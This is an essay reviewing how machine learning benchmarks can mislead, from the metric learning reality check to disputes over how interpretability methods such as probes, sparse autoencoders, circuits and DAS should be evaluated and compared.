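It penalises two images of the same class if the distance between them, d_same, exceeds a threshold m_same, and two images of different classes if their distance d_diff falls below m_diff. The triplet loss compares the distances directly:

max(0, d_same − d_diff + m)

Here the penalty disappears once the different-class image is farther away than the same-class one by a margin m.

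By 2019, many metric learning papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and close to 50% over the triplet loss, on the same few public datasets. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined how these papers had obtained their results and found several problems.

Some papers had compared a new loss on a strong network with old losses on a weak one. On a dataset of bird photographs, before any metric learning, one common network retrieved a correct nearest match 41.1% of the time and another 51.1%. Most papers had no separate validation data. They checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value. The baselines were also poor. An influential 2016 implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers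 copied its low scores instead of rerunning the old losses.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 loss functions using the same network, image processing and batch size. They tested one of these a second time with an added step for selecting training pairs. They tuned each of the 14 setups automatically for 50 rounds on validation data, then trained it ten times with the best settings. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

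| Dataset | No metric learning | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 46.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| SOP (online products) | 50.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

On birds, the contrastive loss beat everything published after it. On the other two datasets, the best newer method improved on it by 4–5% in relative terms. The gains were somewhat larger on a stricter score that also accounts for the order of the results. On cars, the best method scored 28.1 against 24.9 for the contrastive loss, a gain of 13%. So there was some real progress, but it was a small part of what the papers had claimed. Musgrave and colleagues point out that a theory explaining why a new loss works so much better is wrong if the loss does not work better.

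The re-test is limited because equal settings can favour the methods that suit them. Every loss had to use the same network and small batches, and one newer loss, FastAP, improved a lot when Musgrave and colleagues tried larger batches on the bird data.

The re-test did not become routine either. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) followed the same tuning procedure for its own loss and a handful of competitors, but left a re-test of all recent losses to future work. Such a study takes a lot of computing and produces no new method to publish.

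Metric learning had standard datasets, a common score and many competing groups, but it had no independent evaluator with hidden test data, and nobody checked whether the baselines were compared fairly. A field can therefore run what look like head-to-head tests and still learn very little from them.

### What benchmarks cost

Once a field accepts a benchmark, researchers have good reasons to keep using it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use is, drawing on Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets. For each task, such as face recognition, they computed a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use a single one. The median was 0.60 in 2020, and after adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. Datasets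 from twelve institutions made up more than half of all uses.

Popular datasets also spread to tasks they were not made for. Only 7.5% of the image-generation papers in the catalogue used a dataset designed for image generation. The trend towards concentration was weaker in language research, which also relied more on its own datasets. Koch and colleagues could not establish why. They accept that some concentration is healthy, because people can compare results only if they use the same data.

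Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarks turned AI into a "monoculture" by reducing scientific merit to predictive accuracy. In the 1990s, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced those plots. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that takes up the argument, lists boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines among the approaches that faded after deep learning's rise, although they had strengths such as simplicity or explainability. If publication depends on the top score, a researcher's safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

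The timing fits this account, but it cannot show how much benchmarks contributed to the narrowing. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that cheap graphics cards, large datasets and investment by technology companies also favoured deep learning, and they think it impossible to say whether the field would have done better with more variety. One fairly clear consequence is that the winning models were very hard to explain, and researchers had little reason to mind as long as accuracy was the only score.

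The choice of tasks that go into the score can also change which model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took results for about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three models. Many of the models were variants of one architecture, so near-ties may account for some of these differences.

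An average score can hide how well a model does on particular types of task. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) found that a model with a poor overall result on a suite of 19 vision tasks could still dominate certain types of task. Dehghani and colleagues describe a worse problem in reinforcement learning and recommender systems, where researchers have more freedom to choose their own tasks and can pick ones that suit their method.

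Language models have made rankings even less stable, and Hardt points to two causes. The first is that developers train models on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may win because it was trained on more material like the test. Giving every model the same practice data before the test can correct for that. The second, which has no complete remedy, is that benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking. The more varied the tasks, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the leaders.

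Companies also choose which results to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in the releases of only one developer and 38.5% in a single release. Koch and colleagues found concentration instead, but they counted datasets in research papers, where reviewers expect familiar ones, rather than benchmarks in company announcements, where the developer decides which to include.

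Recent proposals for reform differ. In *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a return to refereed evaluation. Under their design, PeerBench, models would take sealed tests under supervision, and test items would be replaced continually and published only after a delay. By contrast, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that benchmark results are too fragile to be relied on so heavily and that experiments should be tailored to the idea under study. Sealed tests would have prevented much of what went wrong in metric learning, but they would not help with questions for which nobody has a suitable score, where the case for tailored experiments is stronger.

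### When rivals disagree about the evidence

Speech researchers disliked the 1987 contest, but they all agreed that a good system should get the words right. Scientists who study consciousness lack even such a basic shared standard for success. Some have tried an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design a study together and commit beforehand to what each result would mean.

The largest such study, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025, tested two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts are causally connected, and its supporters expect the relevant activity mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters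 of both theories and a neutral group of researchers agreed on the design, the conflicting predictions and their interpretation, and registered them in advance. Other laboratories then ran the experiments.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

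Both theories made some correct predictions and some wrong ones. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image was shown, but the predicted sustained synchronisation was missing. Frontal areas carried information about only some aspects of what people saw, and the predicted second burst of activity was generally absent.

The dispute continued after the study. In September 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested predictions with no strict logical connection to the theory's core claims. Supporters rejected the label. Registration was useful because it kept both sides from changing their predictions once the data were in, but it could not make outsiders accept that those predictions were the right test.

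### How far interpretability meets the same conditions

In the speech and ImageNet contests, every entry produced the same kind of output. Speech recognisers, for example, all return a transcript, however differently they work inside. Interpretability researchers can likewise directly compare methods that return a direction in activation space. A circuit needs an extra step before it can be compared with these, and a poor result might come from that step rather than from the circuit itself.

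Interpretability benchmarks can feasibly use hidden test data and a neutral scorer. MIB already hides its test items, and research groups competed on it in a shared task in 2025. Other benchmarks offer less protection against tuning on the test set. RepBench, for example, reports each method at the depth where it scored best, which is a mild form of the practice Musgrave and colleagues criticised. Tuning all methods equally is also feasible but takes considerable resources, and the dispute over steering strengths in AxBench is much like the one over badly tuned triplet losses.

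Interpretability has no obvious counterpart to DARPA, which could make rival camps enter the same contest because it controlled their grants. ImageNet's organisers had no such power, and attracted entrants by offering an unusually large dataset and the prestige of winning. AxBench, SAEBench, MIB and RepBench also came from researchers, who can offer a leaderboard but can't require anyone to submit results.

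Rival camps could agree on predictions in advance, as the consciousness researchers did. A researcher who favours probes and one who favours circuits might each write down how removing a particular direction or component should affect a model's answers, then let a third group run the experiment. They would not need to agree on what an explanation is. This would not answer the 2023 letter's objection that passing the test gives little evidence about the theory behind it.

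The hardest condition to meet is a known right answer. People can transcribe a recording or identify the dog in a photograph, but nobody can look at a language model and write down the true explanation of its behaviour, which is what the methods are supposed to find. One of the two main substitutes is to score a consequence of the explanation, such as whether an edit changes the output as predicted. But an edit can pass such a test for the wrong reason, as Marks and Tegmark's experiment with probable and improbable text suggests.

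Researchers can also plant the answer, by building artificial data or training a model to have a known property. A known answer can expose a faulty score too, as it did in Chanin's audit of SAE metrics. But a ranking of methods on planted answers may not hold for ordinary models. Vision researchers tested whether ImageNet rankings held on other data by retraining the same architectures on ImageNot, where every picture also had a label. An ordinary language model usually has no such label to check a method's answer against.

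## What each paradigm counts as success

When there is no known right answer, researchers judge an interpretability method by something they can measure, and their choice of measure depends largely on their paradigm. This could be a bigger obstacle to head-to-head tests than missing datasets, because a shared test settles little if the two sides disagree about how to score it.

### The measures

The basic score for a probe is its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy may only mean that the probe is good at memorising, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads a word's activation and assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A language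 model has no reason to represent these made-up tags. A probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags may therefore reflect a greater capacity to memorise.

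Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

Not all probing researchers accept this check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in a control task. The best control model therefore only memorises tags, and the task bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

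Control tasks are still in use and appear in a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. A control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

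Steering counts as successful when the model's behaviour changes as intended. Researchers use a keyword search or another language model to check whether the output shows the concept. Most tests also measure the quality of the text, because steering too strongly makes a model repeat itself. *AxBench*, for example, combines ratings of how well the output shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

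A circuit has to be faithful and small. Researchers usually score faithfulness by comparing the circuit's output probabilities with those of the intact model. The whole model would get a perfect score, so faithfulness is informative only when considered with the circuit's size. Definitions of faithfulness also vary. *MIB*, for example, separately scores how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the full model.

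SAE researchers judge SAEs by their reconstruction, their sparsity and how readable their features are. To score readability, SAEBench has a language model describe a feature, then use that description to predict whether the feature is active on each of a set of texts. The score is the share of correct predictions. None of these three criteria directly measures whether the features are useful for anything else.

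DAS researchers measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that work. A high score supports both the hypothesised algorithm and the location of its variable, but only for the kinds of swap tested.

### A worked example

These measures can give different results, as an invented model with three activations shows. The model reads a sentence whose label y is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. Its activations are a, b and c, where a and b both equal y and c is always 0. Its answer is the sign of b + c. The model always uses b and never uses a. Changing c could change the answer, but c never affects it in practice because it is always 0.

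| Number | Accuracy of a probe that reads it | Does adding 2 turn "false" into "true"? | Does swapping in its value from a true sentence do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | No | No |
| b | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| c | 50% | Yes | No |

The probe does equally well with a or b, since both are copies of the label, but does no better than chance with c. In the steering test, a false sentence has activations (−1, −1, 0). Adding 2 to b or to c raises b + c from −1 to 1 and flips the answer, while adding 2 to a has no effect. Patching between real inputs changes the answer only when b is swapped. Swapping c has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0.

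All these results are correct, but they are answers to different questions. Someone who wants a lie detector can use a or b, and someone who wants to control the answer can use b or c. Only b explains how the model normally arrives at its answer. It is also the only number that scores well in every column, so researchers can narrow the choice by using the measures together.

The remaining measures can be applied to the same model. A circuit that contains only b is perfectly faithful and as small as possible. An SAE with just two features, one for (1, 1, 0) and one for (−1, −1, 0), can rebuild every activation exactly with one feature active at a time. A reader could easily label them "true sentence" and "false sentence". That SAE would get top scores for reconstruction, sparsity and readability, but those scores would not show that the model uses b and ignores a.

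DAS reaches 100% by swapping b, but it can also do so by swapping along a direction that mixes all three numbers in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. This swap turns (−1, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 1), which raises b + c to 2, while swapping b alone raises it only to 1. A search that rewards larger changes in the output would therefore select the mixture, even though a and c play no part in the model's ordinary answers.

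### The incommensurability argument

Examples like this suggest an argument that fair tests between paradigms are impossible. It has three premises:

1. Each paradigm has its own measure of success.
2. The measures rank methods differently.
3. There is no neutral measure for choosing between them.

If all three hold, a head-to-head test only shows which method does best by one paradigm's standard, and researchers in the other paradigms have no reason to accept the result.

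Philosophers call rivals incommensurable when they have no common measure. The word comes from geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, applied it to scientific traditions separated by a revolution, such as Priestley's chemistry and Lavoisier's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that such rivals use different concepts and methods to address different problems, which limits communication between them. He also challenged the idea that scientists have unchanging, neutral standards for comparing theories. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* describes how he later narrowed the claim, saying that only some terms fail to translate between rival theories.

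Interpretability is a weaker case than either version. Researchers in all three paradigms study the same activations in the same models, and they understand each other's scores. "Represents" is probably the hardest term to translate between them. A probing researcher may use it to mean that a classifier can read a property from the activations, while a DAS researcher may mean that swapping the property changes the answer as predicted. But either researcher can state the other's meaning and test for it.

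*Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) defines the term as a relation of "incomparability, or limited comparability". Limited comparability is a fair description of probes and circuits, which return different kinds of object and often serve different purposes. They would be incomparable only if the second and third premises held in a strong form, and there is evidence on both.

### Do the measures rank methods differently?

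In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active features per token to about 820. They measured readability with SAEBench's automated score, and measured steering by applying AxBench's method to 100 features from each SAE. They chose each feature's steering strength using five instructions and scored the steering on five others.

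They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks for every pair of SAEs whether the more readable one also steers better. The result is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The correlation over all 4,005 pairs was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they were unrelated.

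The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 at about 50 active features, 0.18 at 160 and at 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. With only 15 SAEs at each level, the negative values could easily be chance. The correlation also varied with the SAE's design. It was 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs and −0.20 for gated ones, though the negative figure is also within the range of chance.

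Wang and colleagues suspected that many readable features steer the model poorly, so they amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing the features with the largest changes improved steering scores by an average of 52.52% over the best existing selection method. Among those features, the correlation between readability and steering performance fell to about zero.

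This is good evidence that readability can't substitute for usefulness in steering. It is weaker evidence that the two measures conflict, because noise in either score also pulls a correlation towards zero, and Chanin found that many SAEBench scores are noisy. Picking features for their effect on the output may also have reduced the variation in steering that readability could predict. The study tested 90 SAEs and no other methods, so it doesn't show whether the choice of measure would change how whole paradigms rank.

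Comparisons between different kinds of method can show larger gaps. For example, Marks and Tegmark's two truth directions were about equally good at classifying but differed almost sixfold in how well they steered the smaller model. So the second premise is often true, but how much the rankings diverge depends on the model and the methods, and can be measured.

### Intervention as a common measure

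In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) proposed judging every paradigm by whether changing what a method has found changes the model's output accordingly. They compared SAEs, probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens, with steering vectors and prompting as baselines. The logit lens applies the model's own last step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map before that step.

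Bhalla and colleagues wrote all four methods in one form. With h for the activation, the method computes readable features z, the researcher edits them, and a reverse step turns the edited features z' back into an activation:

z = σ(h · D)

h' = z' · D⁻¹

D holds one direction for each feature, and σ is a function such as ReLU or the identity. For the logit lens, each feature is a token, so increasing the feature for "coffee" should make the model talk about coffee. An SAE's decoder already maps features back to activations. For the lenses, Bhalla and colleagues approximated the inverse of D. For probes, they added the weight vector directly to the activation, as in ordinary steering. They measured the strength of all these edits on a common scale, ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖.

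The main test used ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An edit counted as a success if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated each output for coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

The two lenses did best among the internal methods on most of the four models. They succeeded in roughly 50–60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of the unedited model's average. On Gemma-2-2B, the supervised method ReFT-r1 was also competitive. Prompting did better than all the internal methods. The probes classified their test sentences with 100% accuracy but needed much larger edits to change the output, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to spurious patterns in the training data. They attribute the SAEs'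 weak results to inaccurate labels, such as "references to coffee" for a feature that sometimes responded to beans in general.

This shows that one test can accommodate quite different methods, but counting words favors a method whose features are tokens. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens at all for a more complex goal, making the model answer in French. The ranking also depends on what they hold constant. The lenses had the best coherence at a given success rate but the worst at a given edit size, because even small lens edits damaged the text.

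Almost every method has some causal use. Researchers can steer a model with either probe weights or SAE features. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input or the model contributed to an output, and researchers can check those estimates by changing the parts. So researchers could judge all the paradigms by at least one common measure.

This doesn't mean intervention should decide every contest. In the worked example, a is a perfect detector but would score zero on any intervention. Different interventions can also give different results, since pushing c changes the answer but swapping it between real inputs does not. And two methods can both succeed without finding the same thing. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE edits and lens edits pointed in nearly perpendicular directions even when both produced the intended topic.

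*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a more general answer. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should predict the answers to questions about the real one, and scores it by

error = average over questions of the gap between the model's answer and the explanation's answer

To use this formula, a researcher must choose the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and a way of measuring the gap. Probe accuracy is one version, in which the questions are about labels on ordinary inputs and the explanation is a linear classifier. For circuit faithfulness, the questions are about what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is disabled. For interchange intervention accuracy, the DAS score, they are about what happens after activations are swapped between inputs.

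The paper argues that no set of choices is right for every purpose, but that once a researcher has made those choices, which explanation has the lowest error is an objective matter. That seems correct, and it greatly weakens the third premise, because a head-to-head test only needs a measure that suits a stated purpose. If two researchers both want to detect false statements, they can use detection accuracy, even if one of them is more interested in circuits.

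### Good scores from random networks

Even a shared measure of success is inadequate if a meaningless result can score well on it. In a 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

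The equivalent test for interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for probes. It trained them to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, and then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The test statistic is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

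A small p means a random network would rarely do as well. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better.

Failing this test doesn't mean that the information is absent. Much of what a probe needs to identify a part of speech is already in the vectors for individual words, and it remains after they pass through random layers. Comparing the probe with a random network shows how much the trained layers added. In the paper's third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced that to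 about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model builds up some geographical information beyond what is in the words.

Other paradigms have the same problem, because a powerful search through a large space tends to find something that fits. The paper cites earlier work in which SAEs found seemingly readable features in random transformers, and circuit discovery and causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, produced explanations of random networks. Geiger and colleagues had already seen this with DAS in very wide random networks.

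Even when a network has learned its task, more than one explanation may get a perfect score. Suppose a model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The model still gives the right answer if a researcher disables either component, so a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, and so is one containing only B. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse by ruling out the full account, which includes both components.

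Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the model outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A. This is a reason to prefer swaps like these to simple disabling, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which swaps will distinguish the rival explanations.

Random networks are easy to add to a comparison. Twenty are enough for a p below 0.05, and some versions of the test need only one extra pass through the network when the method is applied to a finished model. Benchmarks already include simple baselines, and they could include a random network as a standard baseline for every paradigm.

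### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Deciding what is meaningless is harder in a trained network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that methods like DAS can find a direction that changes the output as predicted even though the model does not use it. The only important difference between their toy network and the worked example is that c counts double, so the output depends on b + 2c.

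The direction halfway between a and c leaves out b. Swapping along it from a true sentence to a false one turns (−1, −1, 0) into (0, −1, 1). Then b + 2c is 1, and the answer flips. The swap uses the sentences' difference in a, which the model ignores, to change c, which is normally inactive. A researcher who saw only the perfect score might conclude that the model stores the label along this direction.

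Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John giving something at the store. To complete these sentences, the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that one feed-forward block contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction inside that block and, for comparison, another in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was removed by patching along each direction. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after patching.

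| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Researchers removed a part of each direction that should not matter. The direction in the block lost most of its effect, so they called it an illusion, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. They also found illusory directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that these directions don't depend on anything the block has learned.

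In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include inventors of DAS, repeated the experiment and got similar numbers but drew a different conclusion. They considered the 4.2% of answers flipped the important figure, and took it to mean that DAS had found nothing in the block and that there was no illusion to explain. They pointed out that the preference measure can change a lot without any change in behaviour. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone, but the model still gives the same answer.

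Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in advance, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that reliably removes half the preference is important even if it rarely flips an answer alone. Both points are reasonable. The two groups belong to the same paradigm and looked at the same experiment, but reached opposite verdicts because they relied on different columns of the results.

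Wu and colleagues also objected to the test for illusions. In the toy network, they removed from b the part that the output ignores. Patching along what was left had only 20% of the original effect, so the one direction that both sides consider correct would fail the test. That result depends on scaling. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch regains its full effect, but so does the same patch for the suspect direction. Either way, the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, which has only one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions and different directions did get different results.

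Wu and colleagues also objected to an experiment on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. They replied that such a direction need only represent "return the other answer", and that DAS, like any trained method, should be tested on new examples. Testing on new examples is a sound rule for any comparison that includes DAS, but it doesn't remove the problem in the toy network, where the suspect direction works for every input.

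The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should include. Wu and colleagues regard the directions as real facts about the network's geometry, which a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think such signals are unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should appear in almost every feed-forward block that lies between two communicating parts of a model. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to steer the model, since c can be used for that even if no real sentence ever changes it. But an explanation of how the model answers real sentences is wrong if it relies on c.

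## The argument that interpretability is too young for benchmarks

A benchmark shared by several paradigms may be premature if researchers within one paradigm can draw opposite conclusions from the same results, as they did over illusory subspaces. Some researchers think interpretability as a whole is too young for fixed scores.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave an early version of this argument. It compared interpretability with fields that Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, whose members do not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Such a field can have several rival schools but no framework that they all accept.

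According to *Zoom In*, researchers from deep learning often wanted a benchmark, and researchers from human-computer interaction often wanted user studies. The paper proposed a third approach, based on natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about small parts of a network. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. However, such claims cover far less than the behaviour of the whole model.

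Olah and Jermyn's 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* developed this into a fuller case against relying on numbers too early. They want researchers to look closely at individual results first and to distrust a metric until they know what it means, though they do not oppose measurement itself.

### Unsettled concepts

Olah and Jermyn argue that a score for finding features might measure something that does not exist, because researchers still debate whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. They expect good metrics to come later, as they did in biology, where people saw cells long before they counted white blood cells in cancer research.

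Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, rejects this starting point. He argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. Neuroscientists had already described representations spread over many neurons, and had cooled or burned parts of brains to see what stopped working, much as interpretability researchers disable parts of models. Interpretability researchers also inherited an idea of what counts as a good result. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

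Sharkey still thinks the field entered a crisis in 2025, and the first problem on his list is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. He also accepts that mechanistic interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. The label matters little here because both sides agree that the central concept is unsettled.

The lack of an agreed definition of a feature is a problem for some benchmarks but not others, depending on what they measure. The speech recognition contests didn't need an agreed theory of language, and a test of detecting false statements doesn't need a definition of a feature. A score for how many of a model's true features an SAE has found does need one, so it has no clear meaning yet on an ordinary model.

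### What a single number hides

Olah and Jermyn next argue that any single number hides most of the data behind it. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted.

An SAE's sparsity can mislead in the same way. Researchers usually report it as the average number of features active on a token. Suppose two SAEs have 1,000 features each. In the first, every feature is active on 1% of tokens. In the second, 50 features are active on 10% of tokens and the other 950 on about 0.53%. The averages are

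1,000 × 0.01 = 10

50 × 0.10 + 950 × 0.0053 ≈ 10

Both SAEs get the same sparsity score, but a feature that is active on one in ten tokens is less likely to represent anything specific.

A related premise is that a metric may not measure the property it is named for. Olah and Jermyn complain about papers in which researchers define a metric and measure it carefully but never establish that it reflects what they care about. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", meaning work that looks like science but lacks the substance. Their example comes from their own team at the AI company Anthropic, whose *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the details.

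The team wanted to fix a flaw in the standard SAE penalty. Take one feature with true strength s. In a simplified case, the SAE chooses its estimate a to minimise

(s − a)² + λa

For any s above λ/2, the minimum is at a = s − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates every such feature by the same amount. With s = 10 and λ = 2, it reports 9. Researchers call this shrinkage. The team replaced the penalty λa with

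(A/B) tanh(Ba)

which has a slope of A when a is zero and levels off as a grows. The new penalty still pushes weak activations towards zero but leaves strong ones almost unchanged.

The change improved results on the usual metrics. At a given level of sparsity, the new SAEs preserved more of the model's ability to predict text, often by a wide margin. But the team read the features and found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, in the worst cases on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A, B and the design of the SAE did not help, and the team put the idea aside. In a later Anthropic update, *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to standard SAEs*, Cunningham and Conerly noted that several other new designs also appeared to offer large gains in sparsity and reconstruction, mainly by reducing shrinkage.

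The case is good evidence that two standard metrics can both favour an SAE that people find harder to understand. It is weaker evidence against benchmarks, because the fault was easy to measure once the team knew to check how often each feature was active, and a benchmark could include that measurement. An automated readability score like SAEBench's might also have revealed the problem.

Inspection also has some of the weaknesses of a metric. The team rejected the penalty because its features were hard to read, but readability is itself a proxy for usefulness. Wang and colleagues later found only a weak link between readability and usefulness for steering. The tanh study does not show how well its SAEs would have done on a practical task. Inspection also misses things, because a person can read only a small sample of an SAE's thousands of features.

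### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Olah and Jermyn also argue that a test between hypotheses is useful only if the right one is probably on the list. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a particular rival because they know what each theory predicts. A physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. They think interpretability resembles the second case, and that a single number contains too little information to help researchers find the missing hypothesis.

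Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests only the algorithms that a researcher proposes. Even if one of three proposed algorithms gets a high score, a fourth that nobody considered might fit equally well.

The field's youth matters less for ranking methods, because a benchmark can score a method without anyone knowing why it works. ImageNet's organisers did not have to foresee deep networks for one to win. But nobody could have got the idea for AlexNet from ImageNet scores, and researchers who work only on raising their benchmark scores may stop looking for ideas like that.

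### The signal of structure

Researchers who distrust their metrics need another way to tell real findings from imaginary ones. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument, so it must come from the object under study. They compare it to statistical significance. A significance test checks a particular hypothesis, preferably one registered beforehand, whereas the signal of structure lets researchers rule out chance for a pattern nobody predicted, because the pattern is so detailed.

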